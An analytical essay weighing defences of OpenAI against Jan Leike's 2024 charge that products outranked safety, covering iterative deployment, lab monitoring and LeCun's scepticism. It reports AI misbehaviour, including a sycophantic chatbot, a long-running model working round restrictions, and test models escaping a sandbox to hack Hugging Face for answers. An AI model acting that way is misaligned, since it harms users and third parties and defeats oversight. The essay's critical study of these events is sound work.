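# Defences of OpenAI against the charge that it put products before safety

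## What Jan Leike charged, and the three kinds of reply

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he was head of alignment, and publicly accused it of letting safety work fall behind its products. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, and Leike's team worked on the hardest version of the problem, aligning systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's leaders responded, as did researchers elsewhere who think the danger is exaggerated and people who want AI to advance faster. Their replies deny different things, and some contradict each other.

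The accusation concerned the company's reason for existing. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they feared that such a system might escape human control, and they trusted a nonprofit to build it more than they trusted Google, whose laboratory then led the field. OpenAI later changed its structure to raise tens of billions of dollars.

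### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) the two men wrote that superintelligence, by which they meant AI far beyond the level of AGI, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that they had no method for controlling it.

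OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback for its existing models. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Leike and Sutskever expected them to lose that ability once the model was much smarter than they were. The two planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a vast amount of computing power ("compute") so that it could do much of the remaining work. To check whether they could trust such a system, they planned to use AI tools to help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside a model. They would test the whole procedure by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and seeing whether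 the tools caught them. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

A plan of this kind needs a great deal of compute, and with the announcement OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the following four years. The pledge was a share of the 2023 stock, so if OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, it would come to 2% of the new total. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and described the team as its chief bet on that problem, with other teams contributing.

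The timetable was also unclear. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The magazine's sources agreed that the team had received nothing close to 20%, but that claim concerns OpenAI's record and is disputed. A promise this vague is hard to keep to everyone's satisfaction and hard to prove broken after ten months.

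### The thread of 17 May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. The next day, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned." On 17 May, he explained his resignation in a thread on X. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full thread and many of the first reactions in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024).

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He did not name Altman or anyone else in the thread. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, with work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. He feared that OpenAI was not on course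 to get these right.

Leike's complaint about compute was milder than the one that unnamed colleagues made to reporters. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had "sometimes" struggled for compute, which made the research harder and harder to do. He did not mention the 20% or accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

In a widely quoted sentence, Leike wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Safety culture here means the habits, priorities and procedures that determine whether safety concerns change what an organisation does. The Superalignment team was ten months old when Leike left, so his complaint about "years" covers a period before the team existed, and figures for the team's compute cannot fully answer it.

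Leike ended the thread by demanding that OpenAI become "a safety-first AGI company". He told its employees that he believed they could "ship" the necessary change of culture, and that he was counting on them. He was not asking OpenAI to stop building AGI, though some who replied treat him as an opponent of the whole enterprise.

The thread offers little evidence beyond the testimony of a senior insider. Leike identified no product that OpenAI had launched too early, no test that it had skipped and no warning that a manager had overruled. thezvi guessed that GPT-4o was among the "shiny products". Leike was in a position to know how the company treated his team, but he had also lost an argument over priorities. He then went to Anthropic, a competitor whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself left OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) noted. On the other hand, criticising OpenAI was expensive for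 people leaving it. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that same week that the company's exit papers barred them from ever criticising it, and that those who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Altman admitted that the papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, apologised for it, and said that OpenAI had never used it.

### The end of the team, and two facts in OpenAI's favour

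OpenAI no longer had a separate Superalignment team by the time Leike's thread appeared. The company told Axios that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research and had begun doing so "weeks ago", which would mean the change started before the two leaders left (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). John Schulman, another co-founder, would take over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*.

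How damaging the dissolution was depends on why one thinks safety work needs a separate team, if it does. Axios pointed out that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety groups, and all these companies argued that safety work does more good when it is spread through an organisation than when it is kept in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best guarantee that the work gets resources and a say in decisions. A critic writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the dissolution "wildly irresponsible" for a company that had described its own work as a threat to humanity ten months earlier. The same writer doubted that the team had simply outlived its usefulness, because Leike and Sutskever could then have moved to other well-paid research at OpenAI instead of leaving.

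A more cynical view was that the team had only ever been for show. In the comments on the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, one person called it "safety-washing". Another objected that a company interested only in its image would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying, since the typical policymaker had probably never heard of Superalignment. This commenter thought the team more likely came out of a bargain between factions, one of which had since lost power. It seems right to judge the team by what it cost and whom it could have impressed, though outsiders were guessing about the bargain.

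Defenders could point to the farewell message of Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike and left in the same week. In the message, which thezvi also reprinted, Sutskever said he was confident that the company would make AGI "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. If Leike's co-lead was not alarmed, perhaps Leike's alarm came from temperament or office politics.

Sutskever's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI weakens that argument. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and had written it up in a 52-page document. Such behaviour, he said, was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. He collected the evidence before November 2023, when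 he joined the board's vote to fire Altman, then regretted it and voted to bring him back. He may have sincerely changed his mind by the following May, but it is hard to read his farewell as the considered verdict of a man with no doubts, particularly when OpenAI's exit papers gave leavers a reason to be gracious. However, the testimony concerned Altman's honesty and his habit of setting executives against one another, and Reuters reported nothing from it about the Superalignment team's resources. Sutskever also now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, while holding a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he has reasons both to damage OpenAI and to protect it.

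The other fact was Altman's first response, on 17 May. He thanked Leike for his contributions to OpenAI's "alignment research and safety culture", said he was very sad to see him go, and agreed that "we have a lot more to do". He promised a longer post within days. Defenders could take this as the reply of someone who cared about the problem and bore no grudge. But the concession is smaller than it looks, because a chief executive can agree that much safety work remains and still believe that the company has its priorities in the right order, which Leike disputed.

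### Three things the charge could mean

The line about shiny products is loose enough to hold several accusations, and people who answer it tend to pick one.

The charge could mean that OpenAI did too little research on systems it had not yet built. Leike's complaint about compute and his call to prepare for the next generations of models both fit this reading. Settling the question would require knowing how much compute the researchers got, how many of them there were, and whether the work continued after the team was gone.

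Leike's charge could also mean that OpenAI tested and guarded its present products too lightly. Monitoring and security matter as much for a chatbot already on sale as for its successors, and "processes" presumably include pre-launch checks. But Leike tied his list to coming models, so this reading has the least direct support in his own words. The relevant evidence would be test results, how long testers had before each release, and the harm that products did afterwards.

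The remaining possibility is that concerns changed nothing. Managers could listen politely to a worry and log it without moving the launch date. This possibility bears most closely on what "safety culture" ordinarily means, but it is also the hardest to check from outside, because a firm can publish a good procedure and ignore it. Checking it would require cases in which a safety concern conflicted with a launch, and some account of who gave way.

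An answer to one of these accusations need not answer the others. OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team every chip it asked for and still rushed out a chatbot after a week of tests. Testing every chatbot for six months would not show whether anyone was learning to supervise a machine smarter than its testers. And a company could do both and still have managers who overrule the safety staff whenever a competitor announces something. OpenAI drew part of this distinction in 2023, when it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer.

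### The three replies

One reply, about method, is that releasing products is itself safety work, because wide use exposes a system's flaws early and gives people time to get used to the technology. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The reply mostly addresses the accusation about present products. It can apply to the research on future systems only if the lessons of today's chatbots carry over to much stronger machines.

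Another reply is that the danger Leike feared is remote, or that the people who fear it are an ideological faction a company can do without. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. Fortune (2024) listed him in August of that year with the researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li among those who thought such fears were overhyped and AGI was still decades away. If they are right, denying the Superalignment team resources did little harm. But this reply does not address the accusation about present products, since a chatbot can hurt people whether or not AGI is near.

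The reply about the record is that OpenAI did not neglect safety. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued roughly this in a joint statement on 18 May 2024. This reply can in principle answer all three accusations, but it depends on evidence that outsiders mostly could not see at the time.

The people who make these replies come from different camps. LeCun worked for a rival of OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders could not use his argument without rejecting the company's public warning in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

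Some of the commentators thezvi quoted saw the difficulty even though they did not fear advanced AI. Colin Fraser doubted that OpenAI could afford basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios", but he observed that a core part of the company's public message was that those scenarios were real. Timothy Lee wrote that he was not worried about existential risk and could not say he was upset about the team. But he wanted Altman to say whether he had decided that AI was not dangerous after all, or whether he thought the team had taken the wrong approach or been badly managed. If Altman was still worried, Lee wanted to know whether the team's resources would go to a new effort.

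## The argument that releasing products is itself safety work

In his thread, Leike treated products and safety as competing for OpenAI's attention. Iterative deployment rests on the opposite view, which is stated most fully in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, ten months after Leike left. OpenAI did not mention him there, but if this view is right, a company can be doing safety work even as it releases one product after another.

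### How the argument runs

OpenAI had made a simpler version of the argument before Leike complained. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 that the world would cope better with a gradual transition to AGI than with a sudden one, because people and institutions would have time to see what the technology did, adapt the economy, write regulations and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also hoped that developers would not have only "one shot to get it right". The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explained that the argument was attractive because having real AI systems to think about makes it easier to prepare for superintelligence, both technically and politically.

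In 2025 OpenAI added a theory of how AI progresses to its argument. If progress is discontinuous, and AI jumps from solving toy problems to changing the world, today's systems resemble AGI so little that developers can use them only for practice, by handling them with far more caution than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers can learn about each system from the one before it. OpenAI wrote that it now expects continuous progress, though it used to expect a sudden jump.

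From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI progresses continuously, so the present system resembles the next one.
2. Real use exposes failures that theory and laboratory tests miss.
3. A developer can therefore make the next system safer by releasing the present one and studying what happens.
4. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.
5. So, in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

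The strength of this argument depends on what gradual release is compared with. It is clearly better than building ever stronger systems in secret and then releasing one at full strength, which would leave the company with no experience of running it and the public with no warning. But Leike had asked for more preparation, not secrecy, and a company can release its systems gradually while leaving six months or two years between them. A developer can't work out from the five steps which interval is safest.

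Continuity does not settle the matter either, since continuous progress can still be fast. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. Greg Brockman's description of AI progress partly supports Trager. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he said that AI looks exponential from a distance but that up close "you see these paradigm shifts".

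The steps between releases may also be getting larger. That same month OpenAI reported that each of its researchers was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now handled much of their troubleshooting. According to Fortune (2026), the company stressed that people still set the research priorities and that agents often needed help with longer tasks. Still, if research speeds up and the time between releases stays the same, each new system will differ more from the last.

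OpenAI qualified this argument in March 2025. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and said a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it might keep the model in a controlled setting, give it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These qualifications are sensible, but they mean that even by OpenAI's account, deployment helps safety only under certain conditions.

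### GPT-2, ChatGPT and the burden of proof

OpenAI's example of the old way of thinking was GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write several coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI feared misuse, so it at first withheld the full model and gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration. It then released a partial version, and the full one some months later. In 2025 OpenAI attributed this caution to the belief in a sudden jump.

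Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2, disputed this history. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI put the model out in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution came from thinking of AGI as discontinuous. Brundage has an interest in defending a decision he helped to make, but the order of events supports him. If he is right, GPT-2 was an early and careful example of iterative deployment, although OpenAI now contrasts the two.

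Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release; "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI stated no such rule, and its remarks about trusted users suggest otherwise. But his worry had a real basis, because once release counts as safety work, delay counts as a loss of safety, and anyone who asks for a delay has to show that the danger outweighs the lessons lost. That is a fair demand when the system is weak, but with a strong system the evidence may not appear until there is an accident.

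OpenAI's preferred example is ChatGPT. It called the November 2022 launch "a Rorschach test" because people who expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump saw a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. Brockman remembers a more practical motive, which was to test the computer systems that would serve GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI had already trained, to the public. He did not expect the weaker model to become popular, because OpenAI had needed to pay the roughly 200 people who tried ChatGPT before the launch. His account supports the claim that real use reveals things that testing does not, although in this case it revealed demand. It also suggests that safety lessons were at most a side benefit of the best-known release in the field. Those lessons still count, but a company that releases products for other reasons may not choose the time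 and scale that would teach it most about safety.

### What has to be true of the failures

The method relies on failures, so its value depends on what kind of failures occur. Someone has to notice them, and the developer has to be able to undo them or at least stop them. The developer also has to learn something from them that applies to the next system as well as the present one. And the failures have to stay small, because nothing the developer learned would justify a catastrophe.

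The last condition was easy to meet for the early chatbots. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI acknowledged that its confidence had rested on the models' "own limitations", and that systems able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm were coming soon.

### The flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could endanger their mental health.

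The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users OpenAI tried it on seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

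After two days of wide use, the problem was obvious. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the measurements looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

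This looks like iterative deployment working as OpenAI describes it. People noticed the fault quickly, OpenAI reversed it, and later models would face a new test. OpenAI also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which no laboratory test would have shown.

Still, the case supports the argument less than it first appears to, because OpenAI did not need to release the model to half a billion users to learn that sycophancy was a risk. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour already barred flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model that so clearly broke those rules. The launch process did not include a test for this known fault, and OpenAI did not act on the testers' unease.

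Users' reactions also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small trial before launch misled the company in much the same way. Developers can therefore draw the wrong lesson from real use when what people like differs from what is good for them.

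It is also not clear that the failure was small. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Restoring the old model could not undo anything people had already done on the new one's advice. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had objected a month earlier that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". "Reckless" seems too strong for a company that reversed itself within days. But users had not agreed to the experiment, and OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

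The episode is also relevant to Leike's complaint about culture, since it is a documented case of OpenAI going ahead with a launch despite testers' misgivings. It is an imperfect example because the testers' unease was vague, some of them were worried mainly about tone, and nobody had formally flagged sycophancy.

### The long-running model

OpenAI offered a second case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The paper describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

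Earlier models had generally stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In some cases each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions as a task went on, and trained the model to remember them for longer. It also built a monitor that can halt the work and alert the user. The monitor follows an entire session, while older controls judged one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious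 evasion in the several weeks since.

The evidence that the repair works is weak. OpenAI did not say what share of failures it catches, the sample was small, and the company noted that a replayed model may not misbehave in the same way twice. But the sequence of events is good support for the claim that use reveals failures that tests miss, because OpenAI had a strong motive to find such failures before release and did not find them.

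The same sequence counts against the idea that lessons from one system carry over to the next. OpenAI had been deploying models for years, yet its controls still relied on the model giving up, and some became inadequate when models grew more persistent. Perhaps progress was continuous, with persistence growing gradually, but the safeguards still failed.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but no product was involved. A limited number of employees used the model under monitoring, and the company could withdraw it at once. The experience therefore supports limited trials, and would support public release only if public use could reveal something to OpenAI that staff use could not.

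Wide public use can show how lonely or angry people treat a chatbot, what criminals attempt with it, and how schools and employers adjust. Society cannot adapt to a system that stays inside a company. But when the worry is that the model itself will evade control, a small group of watchful users can find a great deal, and adding millions more brings risk as well as information. Leike's team worked on this danger, so the case for public release is weakest on the subject he cared about most.

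### The Hugging Face breach and Robinson's resignation

Keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe either. On 21 July 2026, a day after it described the long-running model, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such tasks. The models escaped the test environment and targeted Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

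The breach shows how the conditions for learning from failure can fail to hold. A defender of iterative deployment can fairly reply that it happened during a test rather than a deployment. A company with no products could have run the same test and had the same accident.

For releasing products to count as safety work, someone has to notice the failures. Hugging Face detected and stopped an OpenAI agent's intrusion into its systems. OpenAI said that its own security team had also found the unusual activity, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did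 not identify them, so it is unclear how long OpenAI took to notice. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that two OpenAI employees later told a security conference that the origins of the breach went back months.

The damage also spread beyond the company that ran the test. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the matter to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the agents also broke into a customer's account at another firm, Modal Labs. OpenAI said the incident involved four accounts on four outside services and that it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

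OpenAI had built safeguards for its long-running model after the earlier failures, but it deliberately left them off during this test to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is the most awkward fact for the argument, because learning from a failure helps only where the company applies what it has learned.

Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman on why OpenAI had not tested its own defences sooner. Brockman replied that the test did run in a protective environment, that engineers had started building a more secure one early in the year, and that the weaker models of a few months earlier would have found far fewer flaws. OpenAI had since moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. This is a serious response, though it came after another company had been harmed.

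David Robinson drew a harsher conclusion. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in an essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, whereas advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he granted OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable. His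 evidence included the breach. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational paraphrase on a Chinese financial news site, he also described a later failure in which a monitor raised the alarm and staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

An example with invented numbers, which are not Robinson's, shows why this matters. Suppose a company makes ten releases and each causes one failure. If every failure does 1 unit of harm, the total is 10. If the harm doubles each time, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, and the last failure alone does 512 units, more than the other nine together. The company could learn very little about the last release from a good record over the first few.

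A defender could reply that the illustration leaves out learning. Suppose that the first release is certain to fail and that each lesson halves the chance of failure next time. The second release then has a one-in-two chance of losing 2 units, the third a one-in-four chance of losing 4, and so on. Each release has an expected loss of 1, and the total for ten releases is back to 10. Robinson's argument therefore doesn't refute iterative deployment outright, but it does show that the chance of failure must fall at least as fast as the potential loss rises. Even then, the tenth release has a 1 in 512 chance of losing 512 units, and a low average is little comfort if nobody can recover from a loss that large.

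Nobody has measured either rate. Robinson would predict the step from a flattering chatbot in April 2025 to a break-in at another company in July 2026, but two conspicuous failures are too few to establish a trend.

In response to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The pause over the long-running model shows that OpenAI sometimes does this. But OpenAI paused that model after it had misbehaved, and Robinson's complaint was about waiting for failures before strengthening safeguards. OpenAI cannot easily dismiss his comparison with nuclear power, because in March 2025 it named nuclear power and aerospace among the fields it drew on for its own layered approach to safety.

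## LeCun and the accelerationists: a remote danger and an ideological faction

Robinson and OpenAI disagree about how to handle AI that could do great harm. Yann LeCun thinks nobody is close to building such AI, and he told Leike so when Leike resigned. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, for work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI. Other people cared less about how near the danger was than about the safety staff, whom they saw as a faction with its own beliefs. LeCun has made both arguments, and people often treat them as one, but either could be right even if the other were wrong.

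### A system smarter than a house cat

Leike had written that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat, and that Leike's sense of urgency revealed "an extremely distorted view of reality". Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reprinted the post.

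LeCun meant the comparison with a cat fairly literally. That October, he told the Wall Street Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he thought the leading AI models, including those made by his employer, Meta, had none of these.

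The world model matters most, because LeCun thinks planning depends on it. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he explained in April 2026 that a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. An animal or machine that can make such predictions can compare several actions before taking one, and a cat presumably does something like this before it jumps onto a shelf. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict the next word of a text. LeCun thought its huge memory made it seem to reason when it was "merely regurgitating" its training material. He does accept that language models are useful. In dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* he says he called them a dead end only for people who want to reach human-level AI.

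In the other half of his reply to Leike, LeCun compared him to someone in 1925 who urgently wanted to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. Airliners became safe over decades as engineers found and corrected faults, and LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way as it slowly gets smarter.

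He had already used this argument against Leike's team in 2023, when OpenAI proposed to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years. LeCun replied that nobody just "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, let alone in four years. He also told TIME that year, in *Yann LeCun*, that there was no good design for a superintelligent system yet, so engineers had not begun on the problem. He wrote that "we are discussing the sex of angels" until someone has a "semi credible design" (quoted in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*).

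If all this is right, OpenAI lost little by keeping the Superalignment team short of compute, because the team had nothing real to study.

### How the argument has aged

The claim about regurgitation has held up least well. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the mathematical results of 2026, although they deny that such results give mathematicians the understanding that a proof should. An Erdős conjecture resolved in May had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

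Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. Nobody had written these proofs before, so a model could not have copied them from its training material.

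LeCun had made a concession even before the Riemann proof. He said in Seoul on 12 October that today's AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is large, because people use software both to build AI and to attack computers.

Sceptics can still point out that the models needed a lot of human help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) emphasised that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician with expertise in AI, guided the work for months. Marcus thought that current AI could not have done it alone. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can replace Alpöge, but it does not support the idea that Claude was repeating what it had read.

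Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. A model can fail thousands of times and keep only the steps that pass. No program can check which of ten findings matters most, so an AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still choose poorly what to study next.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. The proof leads him to expect that the same methods will work on anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Much research may not be testable in that way, but nobody knows how much of it AI needs to master before progress speeds up. Forecasting has also been poor. By Yudkowsky's account, forecasters still expected the Riemann proof in 2035 a week before it was announced.

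LeCun's points about memory and the physical world have held up better. OpenAI found that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, although its tendency to find ways round restrictions looks like planning of a sort. In *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, Imperatrice (2026) reports that LeCun answered the excitement over the Riemann proof by joking that an AI that still can't drive is an odd kind of superintelligence. Driverless taxis do carry passengers using systems that engineers built for driving, but his point is presumably that a general intelligence would learn to drive as people do.

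But a system can be dangerous without matching a cat's intelligence in every way. A Slashdot commenter observed in 2024 that a coronavirus is far dumber than a cat. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed to understand computer networks, but they did not need a cat's physical skills.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he also had no concerns about the recent incidents, including that breach, because they were "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

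This account of the breach is plausible, but it does not help OpenAI. Although the man who gave it thinks Leike's larger fear is absurd, he blames the breach on a kind of neglect that Leike warned about. Leike had said the company should spend more effort on security and monitoring, among other things.

LeCun is less convincing when he says that the agents did as they were told. OpenAI asked them to do well on a hacking test, but nobody asked them to steal the answers from another company. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which he thinks evolution gave to social, hierarchical species such as ours. Orangutans are clever and have no such desire. He may well be right, but a machine can take a forbidden route to an ordinary goal without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun came close to admitting this at Brown, where he said that an agent unable to predict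 the consequences of its actions "might be dangerous".

LeCun's forecast for human-level AI remains cautious. According to Brown University, he thought people might "at the very best" be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards it. He now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a commercial interest in the failure of language models, though the companies he criticises have a much larger interest in their success. It still seems reasonable to believe, as he does, that human-level AI will require a method nobody has found, but it no longer seems reasonable to infer from this that AI built with present methods can do no serious harm.

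### Must preparation wait for a design?

Some safety work must wait until the system has been designed, because nobody can inspect parts that don't exist yet. LeCun was right to scorn OpenAI's promise to solve superintelligence alignment in four years.

Leike's own aims were more modest than the announcement's. In a 2023 interview he said that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive today could solve that problem. He wanted to align the next generation of models, which he thought would be substantially easier, and leave the one after that for later. This is close to the gradual refinement that LeCun recommends. In his resignation thread, Leike also asked for preparation for "the next generations of models", which OpenAI had a very good idea of how to build.

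Other preparation hardly depends on how a future model is designed. A company can improve its security, or decide who may stop a launch, without knowing how the model will work. Leike's team also studied how people could judge work too difficult for them to check unaided, a problem that would arise with any machine that knew more than its supervisors. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, argue for starting on alignment while superintelligence is still hypothetical, and for improving a system's abilities and its alignment with human values at the same time.

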